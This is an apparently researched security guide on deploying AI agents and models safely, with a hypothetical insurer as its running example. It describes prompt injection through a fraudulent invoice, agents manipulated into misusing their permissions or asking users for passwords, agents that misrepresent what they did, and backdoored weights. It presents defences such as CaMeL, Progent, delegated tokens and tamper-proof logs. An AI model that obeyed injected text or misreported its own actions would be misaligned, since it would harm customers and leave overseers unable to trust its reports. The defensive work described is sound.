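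Attributes also have drawbacks. Someone has to label the medical files correctly, and anyone who can edit the "claim owner" field can give themselves access. Auditors also find roles easier to check because they can see a list of who has each one. The May 2026 guidance recommends role-based management for agents, which seems to conflict with NSA's preference, although NSA helped to write both documents. In practice the two methods combine well. The insurer can use a role to limit what an agent may ever do, and attributes to restrict each request to the current claim.

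### From 400,000 documents to 6,000

Many organisations connect a model to its documents through one service account that can read everything. It is quick to set up, and it makes every user's question equally dangerous. If the insurer does this and the index applies no filter for individual users, any successful manipulation of the model can reach all 400,000 documents. If each query carries the handler's rights instead, and a handler may read 6,000 documents, it can reach:

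6,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent

The insurer can go further by limiting the token to the claim the handler has open. If that claim has 25 documents:

| What the query carries | Documents within reach | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account's rights | 400,000 | 100% |
| Handler's rights | 6,000 | 1.5% |
| Handler's rights, limited to one claim | 25 | About 0.006% |

This applies least privilege to each request. The model works equally well for a handler asking only about that claim, but it can no longer answer questions such as "have we seen this garage before?" The insurer could let handlers explicitly request the wider search, with a separate token.

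The 1.5 per cent applies to one handler's queries. If a malicious invoice appears in searches by 20 handlers whose files do not overlap, the attack can reach 120,000 documents, or 30 per cent of the index. Real handlers share many files, so the total would probably be lower. Rights also vary, and an executive who is allowed to read half of the index exposes half of it whenever they use the assistant. The insurer should give executives' sessions narrower rights than the executives have themselves. The percentage also does not measure how sensitive the documents are.

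### The confused deputy

Security specialists have known for decades that a program with more rights than its user is dangerous. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging information, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

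The compiler had its own authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the output. It couldn't specify which one it was using when it opened a file, so the operating system allowed the access if either authority permitted it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to hand over their own capability for that file, which they could do only if they had one. Token exchange is similar in that the scaffolding presents the handler's authority with the request instead of relying on its own.

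The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors apply Hardy's term to a procurement agent. In their scenario, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases, and reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

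Delegation would not fully solve this, because the procurement agent works autonomously and there may be no user whose narrower rights could limit it. The organisation has to limit the agent itself, for example by letting it draft contract changes but not sign them, and by giving the low-risk tool no path to the payment system.

The same guidance includes a case closer to Hardy's. An insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it deletes the logs, even though the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them. Delegated authority would work well here because the agent could delete files only with the requester's rights. The deletion would fail, but the patch could still be installed under a separate permission.

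### Four rules for agents' permissions

The guidance has dozens of recommendations on identity and privilege. Four of them cover most of what the insurer needs.

An organisation should not use static secrets or share them between agents. An attacker who steals one can pose as a trusted agent, and detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss it. The insurer can search its configuration files and logs for existing keys and replace them with certificates and tokens. (Protecting the keys that remain is a matter of server configuration.)

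Credentials should expire when the task ends. The token for comparing one invoice with one estimate should stop working once the comparison is finished, even if the handler stays logged in all day. For high-impact actions, the guidance recommends credentials issued just in time and fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Short lifetimes put more load on the login service, and an outage there will stop the agent within minutes.

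Every request needs a fresh decision from a central policy decision point. The guidance gives the example of an agent that sorts customer support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent relies on saved authorisation decisions to call account-management functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request could have blocked this, but only if the organisation had also narrowed the component's permissions.

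A person must approve high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. The system's designers or operators decide which actions qualify, and the guidance says they should not delegate that decision to the agent. Its examples of high-impact actions include system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. NIST compares constant requests from agents with "MFA bombing", in which attackers send a user so many login prompts that the user eventually accepts one. A handler who has to confirm 80 routine changes a day will soon click without looking. The insurer might use fixed rules to approve small payments that match the estimate, and show handlers only the exceptions. NIST also mentions "flight plans", where a user approves a series of actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the plan is of little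 use if the agent can depart from it without new approval.

Attackers can also exploit approval prompts. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. A manipulated agent could use this to ask for a password. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way, and the insurer should tell its staff that any password request from the assistant is fraudulent.

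### NIST's work on agent identity

Most of these standards predate AI agents, and NIST is still working out how to combine them. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026), which covers agent security in general. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

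The concept paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards can be applied to agents inside organisations, using products already on sale. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that represents users, objects and policies as a graph. Booth and colleagues devote much of the paper to questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Another is how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from many sources, since the combination can be more sensitive than any single source. For example, a claims handler might have the right to read each of 6,000 claim files but should not receive a list of every customer with a back injury.

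The project excludes both retrieval-augmented generation and agents that come from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore cover the insurer's agent when that agent changes a claim, but not an assistant that only answers questions from the index. The insurer needs the filter on permitted readers in both cases.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November NIST talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Among responses to the separate request for information, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Companies such as Okta and Cloudflare called for unique credentials for each agent, limited authorisation, and revocation at machine speed. Some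 of these companies sell identity services, so their agreement is unsurprising. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, told NIST that users and agents expect finer control than existing identity systems have implemented.

NIST has since finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, on 15 September (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens. The August blog post was the first in a series on agent identity, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites more on a rolling basis, but the draft project description has not yet been published. A company installing an agent in December 2026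 therefore has finished standards for the parts but no NIST practice guide for combining them.

In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Suppliers are already introducing their own controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Buyers should ask such suppliers for the results of tests in which their products were attacked.

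### The valid-credentials objection

The dishonest garage's invoice can get through every identity check, and it is one case of a general objection to zero trust:

1. An access check decides whether to allow a request from evidence about who is asking and what they may do.
2. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has its own genuine identity and the user's genuine authority.
3. If the attacker's instruction asks for something within those rights, the evidence looks the same as for an honest request.
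4. The check therefore allows it.

The reasoning is sound, but the third premise limits the conclusion to actions within the agent's rights. An instruction to open the legal department's files still fails if the handler can't read them. The first premise is slightly too strong, because a policy engine may check recent behaviour and detect an agent that suddenly requests hundreds of files. A single well-chosen request will not stand out in this way. The remaining problem, as one reader commented under NIST's August post, is that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

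Narrowing an agent's permissions is the easiest response and limits what a manipulated agent can reach, but it does not prevent misuse of the permissions that remain. For example, an agent that marks claims ready for payment needs permission to do so, and a dishonest garage needs only to manipulate the agent into using that permission on a fraudulent claim.

A second response is to check the action and the data behind it, as well as the requester. The claims tool does this in a simple way when it refuses to pay more than the estimate. CaMeL, a more general design described by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has one model write a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted documents, much as the insurer's separate invoice reader does. An interpreter runs the program,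 tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

At the insurer, the program would fetch the invoice and the estimate, compare the totals, and mark the claim ready if they match. Text in the invoice could not add a step or change the claim number. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 realistic tasks in areas such as email and banking, and 629 test cases in which outside text is written to hijack the agent. CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. A company that handles payments could reasonably accept that difference. CaMeL is a deterministic defence because its guarantee comes from its design.

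Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues presented in 2025, is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks from about two in five to close to zero. Both Progent and CaMeL depend on their rules. If the insurer's policy lets the agent email any address in a claim file, both systems will allow an email to an address that the garage put there. Neither can establish whether the values in a document are true. If a garage bills for a door it never repaired, at exactly the approved price, the program will find that the totals match.

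Human approval is the last safeguard, and it can catch problems that no rule covers. A claims handler may remember that the same garage sent a similar invoice last week. But the handler sees only what is on the screen, so the confirmation page should take its figures directly from the claims database and the original invoice, not from the model's summary. Even then, the total on a false invoice may match the estimate, so somebody has to inspect the car to find out that the garage never did the repair.

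## Secure configuration of servers, containers and model files

The insurer's certificates, tokens and approval rules depend on the servers that run them. If its inference server accepts requests from anyone who can connect, an attacker can query the model directly instead of tricking it with an invoice. A secure configuration is a set of settings that an organisation has written down, tested and kept in force. Security teams call the written list a baseline, and without it nobody can tell whether an open port is a mistake. Testing is necessary because a setting that looks right in a file may have no effect on the running system.

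Configuration is separate from patching, which replaces faulty code, and from architecture, which covers what components exist and which may connect. The insurer could have a sound design and fully updated software, and still have an inference server that listens on a public address with no login. Patching is becoming more urgent as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to prepare for a rush of updates. A baseline also lets the team compare a server's settings before and after each update.

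### Settings and how to check them

Hardening means removing or restricting every function, account and open port that a system does not need. For an AI server, the main layers are:

| Layer | Unsafe default or habit | Safe setting | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network listener | Accepts connections on every address | Accepts them only on the machine itself or one private address | Request the model list from an outside network |
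| Authentication | Answers anyone who can connect | Requires a credential for every request | Send a request without one, which should fail |
| Container | Runs as root, the all-powerful Linux account | Runs as an ordinary user with few system permissions and read-only files | Inspect the running container as well as its settings file |
| GPU software | Stays at the version that came with the machine | Has the fixes in the vendor's latest advisory | Compare installed versions with the advisory |
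| Secrets | Sit in configuration files and environment variables | Come from a vault and expire soon | Search files, container images and the environments of running programs |
| Stored data | Unencrypted, or encrypted with a key on the same disk | Encrypted, with the key in a hardware security module | Copy a file to another machine and try to open it |
| Data in transit | Plain HTTP inside the network | Current version of TLS, the standard encryption for connections | Try an unencrypted connection, which should fail |
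| Administrators' access | Everyday accounts and laptops | Separate accounts, dedicated machines and a strong second factor | Try to log in as an administrator from an ordinary laptop |

The first two rows are easy to get wrong with Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine until somebody changes one setting. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its local interface requires no login, so anyone who can reach an opened port can list, use, copy and create models.

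Installing Ollama with Docker, the most common container software, can unintentionally open the port, because the example command in Ollama's documentation makes it reachable from other machines. A rule in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not close the port, because Docker routes the traffic around the rule. An administrator may therefore believe the port is blocked while strangers are using it. Cornelißen recommends testing from a different network, such as a phone's hotspot. If the server returns a model list, even an empty one, it is open. A timeout does not prove that the server is closed, since it may still answer on another port, over IPv6 or through a tunnel.

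Even when a model service accepts connections only from the local machine, a web page open in a browser on that machine may be able to reach it through DNS rebinding. This technique makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local service as the same site. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how attackers could have used it to plant lasting instructions in a model, because NVIDIA's NemoClaw software exposed Ollama's interface without a login. Model services on developers' laptops therefore need authentication too.

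NSA and its partners recommend encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the keys in a hardware security module for decryption on demand. The insurer would encrypt its weights file with a data key, and the module would encrypt that key with a master key that never leaves the device. A thief who copied the disk would get both the file and the data key in encrypted form. When the inference server starts, it proves its workload identity and the module returns the decrypted data key.

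The agencies recommend that administrators use privileged access workstations, which are machines reserved for administrative work, so that no one reads email on them. They also recommend that administrators log in with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a hardware security key, whose response works only for the genuine site. Codes sent by text message are not phishing-resistant, because an attacker can capture one through a fake login page and use it on the real site. The insurer should also compare the login keys on each server with the baseline, since an intruder may add one to get back in later.

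### Containers, virtual machines and shared GPUs

NSA and its partners advise running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, of which virtual machines usually provide stronger separation. A container is a group of ordinary programs to which the operating system shows only some of the machine's files, users and network connections. All containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, so an attacker who takes over the kernel from inside a container controls the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it what looks like a separate computer. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, which usually has far fewer functions to attack. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, so many teams prefer containers.

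GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's calculations, weaken the separation between containers. A container that uses a GPU must communicate with the GPU driver, large and complicated software that runs with kernel privileges. A virtual machine can be assigned a whole GPU and run its own driver, so a flaw in that driver does not immediately expose the host.

When programs share a GPU through time-slicing, they take turns on the processor, but NVIDIA's version does not separate their memory. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can instead divide their memory and processing units into as many as seven hardware partitions. This isolates programs better, although containers that use the partitions still depend on the same host driver.

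The insurer's main model needs 140 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it takes up at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs and leaves little room on them for other models. The pressure to share GPUs comes from smaller models, such as the one that turns documents into vectors for the index. Because that model processes invoices from strangers, it should run in a different virtual machine from the inference server, even if this leaves part of a GPU idle.

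CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to the GPUs on their host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a helper program that the toolkit ran on the host with high privileges when a container started. The helper accepted some settings from the container itself, so anyone who could get a malicious container to run could gain full control of the host. On a cloud service where customers share GPU machines, the attacker could then access other customers' data and models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

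NVIDIA received the report on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and published its advisory on 15 July. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8. Administrators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the helper. A CISA assessment from 18 July, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) record, lists no known exploitation. Wiz is inconsistent about the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit. It counts version 25.3.1 as affected but addresses its upgrade instructions to users of earlier versions. The safest check is therefore the toolkit's own version number.

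The insurer does not share its cluster with other companies, but it could still have started a malicious container that an employee downloaded from a public library. The attack would have worked even if the host was not on the internet, so a team that patches its public-facing machines first would have patched this host late. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and it concludes that nobody should rely on containers as the only barrier. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the advice is sound and costs nothing to follow on a cluster that already uses virtual machines.

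### ShadowRay and the dispute over Ray

The insurer might fine-tune its model with Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. For years, anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster's control page could run a program on the cluster without a password. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported this as a vulnerability. OSV's entry *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and marks it as disputed.

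In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Ray's developer, Anyscale, defended the design by arguing that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so a person who can reach the control page gains nothing by attacking it. Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and said that customers must keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. It had not added a login because it feared that users would rely on one too much, but it promised to add one as an extra layer of defence.

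Meanwhile, attackers were using the open clusters. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported the first campaign, which the company named ShadowRay. Many development teams did not know they had a problem, partly because most scanning tools left out the disputed entry. Anyscale responded with a free tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

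In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a second campaign, by different attackers, that may have begun in September 2024 (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to put cryptocurrency miners on every machine in a cluster. They limited their processor use to about 60 per cent and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. They also found database passwords in environment variables. One compromised server had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, but they were operating from GitHub by the 10th. When GitHub blocked them on the 17th, they opened a new account within two hours.

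Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of these servers had been compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks.

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added the login promised two years earlier but left it off by default. That evening the security company VulnCheck filed the unsafe default as a new vulnerability. The CVE programme, which keeps the public list of vulnerabilities, rejected the filing within a week, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) record. It did so because the behaviour matched the vendor's own security model and the filing overlapped with the older entry.

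Ray's login was still optional in August 2026, when CISA added another Ray flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that the flaw let attackers use DNS rebinding to run commands on the laptops of developers who visited a malicious page. Version 2.52.0 had already fixed the flaw, and requiring a login would also have stopped the attack. According to Ray's current documentation, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

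Anyscale was right that Ray worked as designed, and the documentation did warn users, but the defaults also applied to people who hadn't read the warning. Whether this behaviour is classed as a vulnerability hardly matters to an organisation deploying Ray. Anyscale had openly declined to defend the cluster's perimeter, so the customer had to, and a vulnerability scan with no findings could not show whether the customer had done so.

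Even with the new default, every machine and user in a cluster shares one token. The token never expires, and it crosses the network in readable form unless the customer adds encryption. Under the guidance on agents, organisations should avoid static shared secrets like this one. A cluster still needs a private network and an encrypted connection in front of it.

### Counting open Ollama servers

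The most recent scan of open Ollama servers is from 10 November 2026. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 of them and checked their model lists. The lists on 4,209 servers (54.8 per cent) contained signs of outside access, such as models loaded from a bare IP address or named as markers. Germany had the most open servers (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097).

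On 55 servers, the model names contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file. This shows what the attackers were looking for, but not that they got it. About 28 per cent of the servers had models for turning text into vectors, so Rapid7 suspects that many were connected to internal documents. On 79 per cent, the list of models included one that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If the owner had left the server signed in, strangers could have used the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it does not know how many servers were signed in.

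Other counts are far higher or lower:

| Source | When | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days of scanning, published January 2026 | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

These figures were gathered in different ways and do not form a trend. SentinelLABS counted every address that appeared at any time in 293 days, including the 36 per cent that it observed only once. A steadier core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated Cisco's search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and attributes part of the 22-fold rise to Shodan's improved ability to recognise Ollama. Rapid7's scan covers a single day. A comparison that uses one company's method over time may be the safest guide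 to direction. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, provides one, reporting that exposures of AI tools in general rose by more than 60 per cent over nine months.

An open server is soon noticed. In late October 2026, the fraud-prevention company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated Ollama and two similar products. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that the first malicious request came within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Most visitors seem to have been cataloguing the servers, since roughly three quarters of all requests were for model lists, version numbers and similar information, and only about 6 per cent of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. An engineer at the insurer who opens a port for one afternoon's testing should assume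 that someone has recorded it.

### Configuration drift

Ollama is closed to outside connections by default, so most of its open servers were probably exposed by a later change. Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a running system from its baseline. It can happen when an engineer opens a port to fix a problem and forgets to close it, or when someone builds a new machine from an old image. Some of the markers that Rapid7 found in November dated from June, so a stranger's model had been on those servers for five months without anyone noticing or removing it.

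The NSA and its partners recommend keeping "infrastructure as code", the files that software uses to set up each server automatically, in a version control system. The system records who made each change and when, and the team can rebuild a server from the files instead of editing it by hand. The agencies also advise monitoring a model's configuration for unauthorised changes. The insurer could compare each server with its file every night and treat any difference as a fault, unless someone has approved an exception with an end date.

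The comparison has to cover more than production servers. Saglam tells Ray users to check container images, test machines and long-running notebooks (interactive pages where data scientists run code), because old versions tend to survive there.

Updates and rollbacks can cause drift too. In Ray 2.61, a cluster's main machine will not start without a token. An engineer under pressure may get it running again with the setting that turns authentication off, so the nightly check should look for that setting by name. The agencies want organisations to be able to roll a system back to its last working state, but doing so can bring back a flaw patched since then. A rollback should therefore end with the same checks as a new installation.

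### Model files that can run code

The file that stores a model's weights can contain a program as well as numbers. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, traditionally saves them with a Python tool called pickle. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that download software or delete files. Loading an untrusted pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model.

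Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has blocked most such instructions by default. Earlier versions offered this restricted mode as an option, but a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code anyway.

A file in the safetensors format contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. Its first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is raw numbers, which the loading program copies into memory.

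The safetensors format solves only the problem of code in the weights file. A model's download page may also supply Python files that some loading tools will run if the user allows it, and the insurer should leave that option off. A backdoor in the weights survives in any format because it consists of ordinary numbers. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors is also risky because the converter usually has to load the pickle first, so the insurer should do this on a machine that holds nothing of value.

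A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a completely different hash. At a gigabyte per second, the insurer can hash its 140-gigabyte file in under two and a half minutes, which is fast enough to compare the result with the expected hash every time the server starts. This check is reliable only if the expected hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed next to it.

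The developer can deal with this by digitally signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since. The buyer still needs to get the public key from a reliable source. A valid signature is also not evidence of the model's quality, because a developer can sign a model that somebody poisoned during training.

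NSA and its partners recommend signatures and checksums for every component. Their example of protecting both integrity and confidentiality is to encrypt safetensors files. Encryption alone does not always reveal tampering, so the insurer should choose an authenticated encryption mode, in which decryption fails if someone has altered the file.

The agencies also tell organisations not to run a new model in the enterprise environment right away, but to inspect it first in a secure development zone. At the insurer, the procedure could be:

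1. Download the model to an isolated machine that holds no company data or passwords, then cut off its internet access.
2. Check the developer's signature and hash, and reject file formats that can carry code unless there is no alternative.
3. Scan everything in the download for malicious code, including the scripts and settings that come with the weights.
4. Load the model and test its accuracy and its resistance to hostile input. Record any attempt to open a network connection, which a weights file has no reason to make.
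5. Sign the approved files with the insurer's own key, and store an encrypted copy where nobody can alter it. Keep the hash and the decryption key somewhere else, so that one break-in does not yield both.
6. Set the inference server to load only files with the insurer's signature.

The insurer has to repeat the last three steps after fine-tuning, because the developer's signature does not match the changed weights. The third and fourth steps are the weakest. Scanners look mainly for known patterns, and the agencies recommend AI-specific scanners only "if and when available". A test will not reveal a backdoor unless the testers happen to try its trigger phrase. The procedure is good at stopping malicious programs and swapped files, but much worse at detecting a model corrupted by its maker or by someone who tampered with its training data.

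### Confidential computing

Data encrypted on disk and on the network is still readable in the server's memory, where a cloud provider's administrator, or an attacker who controls the host, may be able to copy it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the administrators can read, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. NVIDIA has offered a version for GPUs since its H100 model. It encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU and blocks the host from reading the GPU's memory, although on the H100 that memory is not encrypted.

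The customer also needs evidence that the protection is on, which remote attestation provides. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The insurer could keep the decryption key for its weights in a separate service that releases it only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the expected value. If someone at the cloud provider had altered the software, the hash would not match and the service would withhold the key.

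Attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much processors' security protections depend on who can physically access the machine. *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. The device behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects memory accesses, which defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. *WireTap*, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, monitored DDR4 memory traffic and recovered an attestation key from an Intel processor.

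*TEE.fail*, published in late October 2025 by a team that again included Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, extended the method to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The encryption on these chips always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work back to secrets. The team extracted attestation keys and used them to forge the evidence for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs as well.

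Forged attestation is worse than one leaking server because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine in another building pass as a protected one. The insurer's key service will then send that machine the decryption key for the model weights. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are designed to resist. That position is consistent, but many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust whoever runs the building.

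*StackWarp*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, describes an attack that needed no physical access. The attack used a flaw in AMD processors that let someone who controlled the host interfere with calculations inside a protected virtual machine. AMD issued patches, but the design choice that the memory devices exploit cannot easily be changed in existing chips.

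Confidential computing is still worth using against a remote intruder on the host or a curious administrator without physical access to the hardware. The insurer should apply the processor updates, have its key service reject machines that lack them, and ask the cloud provider who can enter the server rooms and how it would detect an added device. An organisation whose model weights would attract a foreign intelligence service should keep them on machines whose location and guards it can check itself.

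## Detecting and containing a breach

An attacker may still get in even if the insurer segments its network, checks every request and verifies every model file. The insurer can therefore plan on the premise of "assume breach", which NSA's zero-trust primer describes as operating and defending resources as if an adversary were already present. Before installing anything, the insurer can work out who would notice if an attacker had controlled the document importer for several days, and what that person could do about it at two in the morning.

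The assumption that a breach will happen predates AI agents. CISA's *NSA Releases Guidance on Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) summarized zero trust as a strategy that assumes breaches "are inevitable or have already occurred".

Prevention still matters, and NSA's definition also requires organisations to deny access by default and scrutinise every request. As an invented example, suppose attackers make 200 serious attempts on the insurer in a year and its controls stop 99 per cent of them. Two attempts succeed, and a small security team can investigate both properly. If the controls stopped only half, the team would face 100 intrusions and would probably miss most of them.

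An attacker who gets in may need little time. The FBI's December 2026 guide, *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, cites 2025 figures from two security firms. One firm reported that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions the other firm investigated, attackers got to data theft in 72 minutes. Both figures come from the firms' own cases, so they may not hold elsewhere. Still, the FBI seems right to conclude that waiting for the usual approvals may delay a response until after the attacker has finished.

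### Logs outside the intruder's reach

NSA and its partners ask for logs of a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds tool calls in a form people can read, the information each tool retrieved, and every change of identity or privilege. For the insurer, that could mean:

| Event | What the log holds | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
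| Question | Handler, session, time, text | Whose account the attacker used |
| Retrieval | Identifier and hash of each passage | Which document carried the instruction |
| Tool call | Tool, values sent, old and new contents of each field | Which claims to correct |
| Permission change | Account, new right, who granted it | When the intruder's access grew |
| Refusal | The request and the rule that blocked it | What the intruder tried without success |

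Permission changes deserve their own entries because, once an intruder has widened an account's rights, everything the account does afterwards looks authorised.

The insurer's log service is one of 12 services in the cluster, and four of the others can connect to it. An attacker who takes over any of those four might find a flaw in the log service and erase the evidence. In its 30 November 2026 alert on AI-driven intrusions, CISA therefore tells organisations to move logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. The insurer could forward each entry within seconds to a store outside the cluster. The cluster should be able to add entries to the store but not change or delete them, and the store's administrators should have no accounts in the cluster. An intruder could still send false entries or stop the flow, so a sudden stop in entries should also trigger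 an alert.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also says agents should have no write access to logs. This works if the proxies and the claims tool record what the agent asked for, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account of its actions. The guidance warns that some AI systems misrepresent what they have done, and recommends flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If an agent asks to delete a log, a person should review the request before it is carried out.

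The FBI advises keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days. That is a sensible minimum, but some of the open Ollama servers that Rapid7 scanned in November had carried a stranger's marker since June. An owner who deleted logs after 90 days could no longer find out how the marker got there.

### Full prompts and privacy

An insurer's complete log of prompts is a privacy problem because it contains details of customers' injuries and bank accounts, and shows what each employee asked and when. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company documents and secret keys in one place. But if the insurer keeps no text, an investigator cannot read the instruction that made the model approve a false invoice.

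A workable compromise is to keep two logs. The first records who asked, which passages the index returned, which tool ran and what it changed, but none of the text. The second holds the full questions and answers, encrypted, for perhaps 30 days. Opening it requires two people and a stated reason, and the system records each opening. If an alert concerns a particular session, the insurer keeps that session's text until it closes the case.

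Logging the passages that a model retrieves takes little storage, whether the log keeps their full text or only identifiers and hashes. If 2,000 employees ask ten questions a day and each question brings in 40 passages of 2,500 characters, the full text takes about 2 gigabytes a day. Identifiers and hashes take about 40 megabytes a day, so a year of them fits in 15 gigabytes. Reading the logs is harder than storing them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes agents' logs as often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it difficult to extract anything meaningful.

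Under this compromise, if the insurer discovers an attack on day 40, it no longer has the handlers' questions. The investigator can still recover the malicious invoice if the file store keeps old versions, and can use the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. This is probably enough for attacks that arrive in documents, but it is less helpful for investigating a dishonest employee who typed the harmful instruction.

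Automatically redacting names helps, but it misses some and may remove evidence. Investigators don't need passwords or access tokens, so the logging software should strip them out before it writes anything. The insurer should also tell staff what it records and who can read it. If employees suspect that managers read their questions, some will switch to an outside chatbot that the insurer doesn't log.

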